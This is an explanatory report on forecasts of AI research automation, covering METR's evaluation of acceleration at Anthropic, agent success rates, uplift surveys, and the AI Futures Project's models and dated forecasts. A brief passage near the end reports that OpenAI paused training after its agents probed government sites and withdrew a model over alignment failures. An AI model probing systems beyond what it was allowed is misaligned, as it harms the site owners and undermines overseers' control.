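The cause of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the evaluation, reads the findings as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section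 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI published the share of real research tasks that its agents completed each month from January to July, broken down by task length. In November it extended the series and revised its method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart covering only one period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

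Naam uses these data to calculate 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He compares these horizons with ECI-based ones that are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's.

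OpenAI's October success rates, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, allow a rough check on the 16 minutes. If typical tasks in those ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logit of success falls by 0.46 when the length doubles. METR's curve then gives these horizons:

- a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours
- an 80% horizon of 16 minutes

The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since only his includes an upward adjustment. But the slope of 0.46 is close to the 0.41 estimated from METR's data for Claude Opus 4.5, so success at OpenAI falls with task length at a similar rate to success on METR's tests.

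By the same calculation, if 10% of the tasks were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the others would be 26 minutes, and if 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. The audits of SWE-bench make such shares plausible, since researchers in a hurry may not describe their tasks any more carefully than SWE-bench's tasks are described. But even 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of the 9 hours that the ECI predicts.

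### Whether the horizons measure the same thing

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam accepts a tenfold allowance for this, and ErnestScribbler found that METR's human times could be off by a factor of 2.3. If both were as large as possible and in the same direction, they would together explain a 23-fold gap, which is still less than 33-fold or 41-fold. However, the 9 and 6 hours come from the ECI rule of thumb, not from METR's tests, and the rule may be wrong for recent models.

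A more serious difference is that METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas researchers at a company choose what to hand over, and people trust agents with harder work as the agents improve. METR warns in its write-up of a survey of technical workers that data from everyday use typically suffer from this kind of selection effect.

An invented example shows how this could hide progress. In June, agents complete 60% of tidy two-hour tasks and 20% of messy ones, and 80% of the tasks researchers give them are tidy. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%. By October, the agents complete 75% of tidy tasks and 35% of messy ones. Because of this improvement, researchers now give them more messy tasks, which make up 60% of the total. The overall success rate is now 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 35%, or 51%, about the same as in June, even though the agents got much better at both kinds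 of task.

Naam claims that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He may be right that AI is improving slowly at messy work, but growth would also have looked slow if researchers had started giving their agents harder tasks. Four months is also a short period, and Google's single chart can't show a trend. OpenAI could settle the question by saving a sample of its researchers' tasks and running each new model on them.

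Selection can also inflate the agents' published success rate. Researchers probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to ruin, so the rate across all of the company's research would be lower.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay milestones on real work by about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam himself notes that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings.

Naam's short horizons are consistent with METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic. Staff told METR that research goes faster mainly because AI assists people, not because it works alone. A researcher can split a day's work into 15-minute pieces, hand most of them to agents and check the results. She may finish much faster, even if no agent could be trusted with the whole day's work.

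### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. This allowed it to rate a very large amount of work, but the models may share Claude's blind spots or overstate its role. If Anthropic switched to a newer model for the August ratings, part of the rise could come from the change in rating model. Employees could check for these problems by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

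Also, the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26% is a share of working time, that share now takes people no time, and the other 74% goes at the old speed, then the same staff would work 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That is well short of a doubling in researchers' speed, let alone in overall progress. So if METR is right about AI's effect, most of it must come from help with the work that people still lead.

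Two data points are weak evidence of when the index will reach 50%. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches that level in February 2027, while a logistic curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. All of these projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

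### More code and more research

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they produced eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and the other half reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 50/8 + 50, or about 56 hours, so she is 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she would be only twice as fast.

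However, this researcher would merge only 1.8 times as much code, because each project still needs the same amount. If she merges eight times as much, she must have changed how she works. Perhaps she runs more variants of each experiment, or builds tools she wouldn't have bothered with before. The extra code has some value, but usually less per line than the code she would have written anyway.

Economists often model this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is a product of inputs raised to fixed powers. If coding and other work matter equally,

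research output = √(code × other work).

In this model, eight times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. Each doubling of code raises research output by about 41%.

Kwa tried several standard models, and all of them gave an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which may not be true. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and the model above gives an uplift of exactly 2. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

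### Timing people and asking them

The most direct way to measure uplift is to time people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

Developers now use far better tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The error of about 40 percentage points in the developers' own estimates still matters, because most later evidence on uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

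METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. For example, suppose half of all developers are three times as fast with AI and the rest are 1.2 times as fast. If the first group stays away, the trial measures a speed-up of 1.2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could say exactly how much time they had spent on each task.

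Surveys avoid these problems, but they rely on people's guesses. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

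The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one of those questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

METR is wary of these answers. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial or because AI helps less with their work. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who are keen on AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey about it.

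Reported productivity gains are much higher at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR treats the poll answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

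In a May review, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report to argue that its model could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." It recommended better surveys and later suggested that companies ask managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become.

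### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if a figure for researchers' uplift were correct, AI progress would speed up by much less, because researchers are only one input. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to find how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be.

She starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons: companies train them with more computing power, and researchers find algorithms that use the power better. If computing power grows at its usual rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let c be the share of normal progress that comes from computing power, and m the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. Overall progress then speeds up by

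c + (1 − c)m.

To double overall progress, m must be 2.5 if c is a third, or 3 if c is a half. This matches Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and uses a Cobb-Douglas function, as in the coding example. If the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, m is the square root of the labour uplift. An m of 2 to 3 therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

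The table applies the same model to several levels of uplift.

| Labour uplift | Overall speed-up if c is a third | Overall speed-up if c is a half |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3x | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5x | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10x | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 12x | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Cotra thinks the true requirement may be around 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers then need increasing help to keep up the new pace. By 10x she means that a researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and coding done in one day. This is not the same as giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one.

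She notes that this is close to the 12x that Anthropic's employees report. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the employees' figure may describe speed more than value, and people in METR's survey reported much smaller gains in value than in speed. If the true uplift at Anthropic were only 2x, the model would give an overall speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3, and other causes, such as the growing inputs that Imas and Garicano describe, would have to explain most of METR's doubling. For AI to raise the pace by a factor of 1.8 on its own, as METR's estimates imply, researchers would have to be about five to seven times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR surveyed people months earlier, when they had weaker models than Anthropic's staff had in October, so an uplift that large is possible, but nobody has measured it in a trial.

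## Quantitative models of coding automation

The AI Futures Project uses quantitative models to turn measurements like METR's into dates. The forecasters enter estimates, such as how fast time horizons double, and the model calculates when AI would reach each milestone. The dates are only as reliable as the estimates, but outsiders can see which estimates matter most and try their own. The group replaced its main model in December 2025 and has revised its inputs several times since. In November 2026 it revised its forecasts again because METR's findings at Anthropic implied progress that was very unlikely under the model.

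### The two methods behind AI 2027

The forecast behind *AI 2027* was for a superhuman coder (SC), a stronger milestone than Automated Coder. Under the definition in AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a company with an SC could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. An SC carries out experiments but doesn't need to be able to choose them.

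The forecasters used two methods. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the task length they thought a superhuman coder (SC) would need. The other started from the date when AI would saturate METR's RE-Bench benchmark and added time for AI to overcome each remaining difference between the benchmark and real work. For example, real projects involve far more code and often give no quick sign of whether a change has worked.

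Suppose, with invented figures, that AI saturates the benchmark in March 2026, then needs eight months to handle larger projects, six more to work without quick feedback, and another four to become cheap and fast enough. The SC would arrive in September 2027, or in March 2029 if each gap took twice as long to close. Nobody had measured how long such gaps take to close, so the actual estimates were largely guesses.

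The model's median for SC was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model left out problems nobody had thought of.

### The faster-than-exponential curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* argues that the early dates came largely from an assumption that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

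Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

This never exceeds 50 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in a little over four years, wherever it starts.

| Growth from a 15-minute horizon | To 2,000 hours | To 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5 months | 65 months | 81 months |
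| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 37 months | 41 months |

Making the required horizon ten times as long delays the forecast date by more than 16 months on the exponential curve but only about 4 months on the faster curve. Starting from a measured horizon one-tenth as long has the same effect. Once a forecaster has chosen the faster curve, the date therefore depends little on either horizon.

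Two reasonable arguments support such a curve. A person who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. And if AI ever handles tasks of any length as well as people do, its horizon relative to people becomes infinite. But neither argument determines how much shorter each doubling should be, and METR found that horizons up to March 2025 fitted an ordinary exponential much better than a hyperbola. Lifland released an improved version of the model in June 2025. The critic thought it answered some of the objections, but not most of them.

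### From computing power to Automated Coder

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaced both methods in December 2025 with a single model that runs from today's AI to superintelligence. It forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The model is built on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company triples the computing power it uses, and new algorithms halve the amount needed for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. In the August 2026 version, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That version started from an ECI of 161, rising by 15 points a year.

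The next stage calculates how much effective compute AC requires. The original version did this with time horizons. The forecaster estimates the current doubling time, how much shorter each doubling is than the one before, and the 80% horizon that AC requires. The model then calculates the effective compute at which AI reaches that horizon. The new model therefore keeps the faster-than-exponential curve, but as an adjustable setting. The AC date is very sensitive to all three estimates.

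Each forecaster gives a range of plausible values for each of these estimates, and a computer draws from those ranges repeatedly to simulate many futures. The forecaster may then adjust the resulting median to account for anything the model leaves out.

### Research taste and feedback

The model represents research taste, the skill that SAR adds to AC, as a multiplier on how much a researcher learns from a given amount of experimentation. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimated that the best researchers learn about four times as much from their experiments as a median researcher does.

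AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how fast it improves strongly affects how soon SAR and superintelligence follow AC. Lifland raised his estimate of this rate by about 10% in August after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which was developing a test of research taste. Halstead reported that in those results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers.

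In the last stage, better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs this feedback against diminishing returns, which arise because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work.

A simple calculation shows how the two forces compete. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

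2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and progress accelerates rapidly. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is a half, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

The AI Futures Model also includes computing power for experiments, which AI researchers can't increase just by working faster. Under one set of Lifland's estimates, research taste alone was enough to cause runaway progress in 38% of simulations, and the median time from AC to superintelligence was five years. Lifland and Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff, with medians of two years and a year and a half, respectively.

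In August 2026 the group corrected an omission that had made some simulated takeoffs too fast. Earlier versions had ignored the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training algorithm.

### The forecasts since April 2025

The table separates the forecasters' own medians from the dates their models gave.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
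| April 2025 | SC | *AI 2027* model | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland's own | 2030 |
| December 2025 | SAR | Kokotajlo's own | 2031 |
| before April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's own | late 2029 |
| December 2025 | SAR | Kokotajlo's own | 2031 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's own | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | AC | Lifland's own | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | simple uplift model, Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
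| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's own | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | AC | Halstead's own | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | AC | Lifland's own | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo's own | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's report | February 2027 |
| November 2026 | SAR | all the authors' own | 2027 |

In August the three forecasters disagreed mostly about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. But their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

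### What changed in April 2026

In April, AI Futures Project gave four main reasons for moving its AC forecasts about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. These starting points were slightly earlier than the medians they had given in December. Two of the reasons involved new data: METR's release of Time Horizon 1.1 and results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Largely because of this data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

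The fourth reason was that Kokotajlo changed an assumption after Opus 4.6, cutting the required 80% horizon from three years to one. No measurement shows how long the required horizon should be.

A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Suppose the best 80% horizon was one hour in early 2026, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

- Three-year requirement, doubling every 5.5 months: 69 months
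- Three-year requirement, doubling every 4 months: 50 months
- One-year requirement, doubling every 4 months: 44 months

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower required horizon brings it forward by another 6. The full model gives earlier dates than this calculation because it allows for accelerating growth, but the comparison suggests that the doubling-time data mattered more than the lower requirement. Lifland's forecast supports this, because it moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's even though the group reported no cut in Lifland's required horizon.

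Kokotajlo's forecast may still count the evidence from Opus 4.6 twice. The model's long measured horizon brought the date forward, and so did his conclusion, based on the same model, that a shorter horizon would be enough. The second change is justified only if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested. He may well have thought so, since coding agents had become much more popular over the same months. Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release.

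### The uplift anchor

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways, which they call anchors, to estimate when AI will reach AC. They wanted alternatives to the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon AC requires. They gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

The simplest version of this method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the improvement due to AI, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at AC and d is the doubling time, the wait is

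d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2x in August 2026, that (uplift − 1) doubled every 5 months, and that AC corresponded to an uplift of 20x. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

Kokotajlo had little firm evidence for his 2x estimate. METR's later trial of developers had measured 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low because of who took part, while employees in an Anthropic survey in April had given an average answer of 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time and keeps the others the same.

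| Change | AC date |
|---|---|
| none | May 2028 |
| uplift already 4x in August | September 2027 |
| uplift only 1.2x in August | May 2029 |
| doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC at 32x | September 2028 |

The 32x figure is the full AI Futures Model's median-case value for AC. The simple version uses 20x to allow for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people would, which the full model ignores. Using 20x instead of 32x changes the date by less than four months, so the uncertain AC requirement matters less here than in the time-horizon method. Today's uplift and its growth rate matter more, and the evidence for both comes mainly from asking people.

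The growth rate is especially uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model on which the later answers were based, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. If respondents always exaggerated their uplift by a similar proportion, this would distort the growth rate less than the level, but if they had started to exaggerate more, the growth rate would also be wrong.

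The full model uses the same estimates but lets growth change over time as AI speeds up AI research and the supplies of computing power and researchers change. It treats the share of coding tasks that AI can do as a logistic curve, which is nearly exponential while AC is still far away.

### The revenue anchor

The other new anchor uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecaster guesses what that revenue would be when the company reaches AC. If the guess is 30 times today's revenue, AI has to gain about 22 ECI points, which would take about 18 months at 15 points a year.

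Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but is less informative about coding. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than to train new models. The forecasters expected Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow soon, and their median estimate of current growth was five to seven times a year.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him almost the same AC date. This agreement is only modest evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing estimates, but admitted they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his own uplift estimates.

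Kokotajlo's own forecast was only a month earlier than the full model's. Halstead thought the model was overconfident when run with his estimates, so he lowered its chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, which may not hold where companies can't rely on synthetic data.

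### How METR's report became a 1.7x speed-up

Lifland and colleagues based their 1.7x on METR's estimates that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up. Their figure matches the earlier calculation in which the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The uncertainty in METR's estimate carries over to this figure. With the same 80% share, an overall speed-up of 1.3x gives an AI-attributable speed-up of about 1.2x, and 3x gives about 2.4x.

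To compare this with *AI 2027*, the team used its model to reproduce the scenario's rough course. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the reproduction reached a 1.7x speed-up in about April 2027. If METR was right, real companies had reached that five months sooner. In August, the team had thought that AI was progressing only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

Even Kokotajlo's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November, and Cotra's model of how research labour turns into progress helps explain why. By Kokotajlo's estimates, coding uplift should have grown from 2x in August to about 2.5x in November. In Cotra's model, even a 2.5x uplift to all research labour, not just coding, would have made overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. A 1.7x speed-up requires a labour uplift of about 4x to 6x, so (uplift − 1) would have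 had to more than triple in three months.

Other forecasters expected even less. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi.

### Extrapolating to Superhuman AI Researcher

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when SAR would follow. All the dates in this table are for SAR.

| Method | SAR date | Includes further speed-up from automation? |
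|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x in November | February 2027 (median) | yes |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | no |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | during 2027 | yes |
| Rising uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | not stated |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 | no |
| Self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 | no |

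The research taste method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at the recent faster pace but doesn't accelerate further. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The labour method projects exponential growth from employees' estimates of their own uplift. Those estimates may be too high, which would make the date too early, but the authors also think growth may be faster than exponential. The automation method extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of the company's research AI does at each level of independence.

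The method based on ECI points is consistent with the 1.7x figure only if each point gained on the ECI has recently raised AI's uplift in software research by a larger factor than before. If this factor keeps growing linearly and the employees' reports are accurate, the method predicts that SAR will arrive in December 2027. If AI was giving no meaningful help a year ago, it predicts July.

In the model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, superintelligence arrives in around a year, but only if better software can drive runaway progress without faster growth in hardware. SAR would have to come before that, so it would arrive in 2027.

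The filtered model starts with the simulated futures from the AI Futures Model. The team discarded every future that didn't match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 and calculated the median SAR date in the rest. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures had a speed-up of 1.7x or more by then, so the February date depends on how the model behaves in those few futures. If METR's estimate is right and a structural flaw in the model made it look unlikely, the remaining futures may have the right speed-up for the wrong reasons.

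In the median surviving future, AI's research taste matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. It would then have to improve from median to top-level in about five months. P-Zero Research's early results make this somewhat more plausible, at least for verifiable tasks. METR later found that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is evidence against it.

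The team also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November. This moved the median later, because most futures that reach 1.7x by November grow even faster than 1.2x to 1.7x in six months. That growth is still very fast, since the part of the speed-up above 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

After weighing all this, every author thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Before the report, Lifland's median for SAR had been around 2030.

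### Possible faults in the model

In an analysis they called highly preliminary, Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's structure and in the values they had given it. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is already close to AC.

Their extrapolations suggest that they may also have set AI's research taste too low, because the surviving futures usually had better taste in September than the model had predicted. The need for more uplift per ECI point suggests that they may have underestimated how useful each improvement would be to researchers.

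The model may also have used an outdated pace of progress. It started from a gain of 15 ECI points a year, whereas METR's chart for Anthropic shows the rate rising from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网. The chart uses Anthropic's version of the index, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and METR found a smaller acceleration when it included other developers. But if the leading company's models were improving that fast in August, the group's forecast was too slow when it was published.

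Alternatively, the August forecast may have been roughly right and the 1.7x too high. If AI had caused 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would be 2^0.4, or about 1.3x, which is close to the result of the rough calculation from Kokotajlo's August estimates. Most of the surprise therefore depends on METR's figure for AI's share.

### Critics of the 2027 forecast

METR's figure for AI's share is also the hardest for outsiders to check. 凤凰网 reports that, according to the AI Futures Project, METR's published chart supports the 1.9-fold rise in benchmark progress, but there is much less public evidence for the 80% share or the 1.7x speed-up that follows from it. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that METR's report "is missing too much." Cotra, who takes the risk of runaway progress very seriously, also wants far more concrete evidence.

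The redactions weaken some of the forecasts more than others. The filtered model depends directly on the 1.7x. The straight-line forecast of research taste depends more on the measured pace of progress, whatever caused it, and still puts SAR in 2027. But the plausible settings for that forecast were chosen using the filtered model, so the two aren't fully independent. Several of the other methods use data from Anthropic's employees or the company's own ratings of its automation, so a bias at Anthropic could make all of those methods' forecasts too early.

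According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to the one METR used for Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers still found AI very valuable, and many used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The difference may mean that Anthropic is ahead in automating its research, or that it was catching up after a slow period. The second explanation would weaken the SAR forecast, but the first would leave it largely intact, since only one company has to reach the milestone.

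Naam rejects both the original *AI 2027* forecast and the group's recent updates, because agents at OpenAI and Google can reliably finish only very short real-world tasks. His evidence is strongest against forecasts that convert benchmark horizons directly into an AC date. It is weaker against the uplift anchor, because agents that need frequent checking can still save researchers a lot of time. But SAR requires AI to work without those checks, so anyone who forecasts it for 2027 has to explain how agents will become reliable on longer tasks within about a year.

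The group's own estimates also show an odd reversal. Second Thoughts had pointed out earlier that, by the group's grading, uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. By November, the group thought AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift and overall acceleration are different, but they should rise together, so either AI's usefulness grew extremely fast during 2026 or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

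Mowshowitz agrees that the forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people have moved them too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 even without a slowdown. He argues that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date greatly, and that the measurements are noisy. The AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%, but the two estimates may still be close.

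### The no-slowdown condition and the pauses of 2026

The AI Futures Project did not always say whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. In August 2026 its forecasters said they hadn't thought much about the question, and that some of them had been assuming no slowdown even though the model's documentation implied otherwise. They decided that future forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This change may explain some of the difference between the April and August forecasts.

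The November forecast has a looser condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which matters because companies had already slowed down a little. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company had stopped training its newest models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

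OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by early December, when *AI #197* called it the latest frontier model.

These pauses made development slower than was technically feasible, so a strict reader could say that the August condition has already failed. They probably don't amount to a substantial slowdown. A company that stops all its research for two weeks loses only about two weeks, and these pauses covered only part of the companies' work. A rival that keeps going can also reach SAR first. But the forecast doesn't specify how long or widespread a slowdown must be to count as substantial. If SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 and companies have paused several more times, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast was wrong.

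A larger slowdown now seems more plausible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and then wrote a second essay on what AI legislation should include. The AI Futures Project, whose forecast assumes no such slowdown, is campaigning for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) can be used to estimate the effect of a larger slowdown. It assumes that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. If horizons currently double every 4 months, growth from a 40-hour horizon to a month of work would then take about 16 months instead of about 8. The model excludes runaway progress from software alone, so if AI can drive such progress, a limit on new computing power would delay SAR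 by less than this calculation suggests.

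## How individual forecasters revised after major releases

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought there was a 25% chance that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He cut this to 15% after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by March 2026 he had raised it to about 26%.

Individual forecasters usually explain their revisions, which helps readers tell why a date moved. A forecaster may decide that AI is improving faster than she thought, or that a milestone requires less. Either change brings the date forward, but only the first changes how well she expects the next model to score on tests.

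### GPT-5 and the case for later dates

Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, particularly in programming whose results a computer can check. In that case, the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks might have reached 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Companies had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, without a very large jump in ability.

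Progress had still been fairly quick. In his Redwood Research post on GPT-5, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But the results also fitted a single jump with OpenAI's o3 followed by a return to roughly the old rate, so he projected a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years.

He reached 15% by considering what AI would have to do before the start of 2029:

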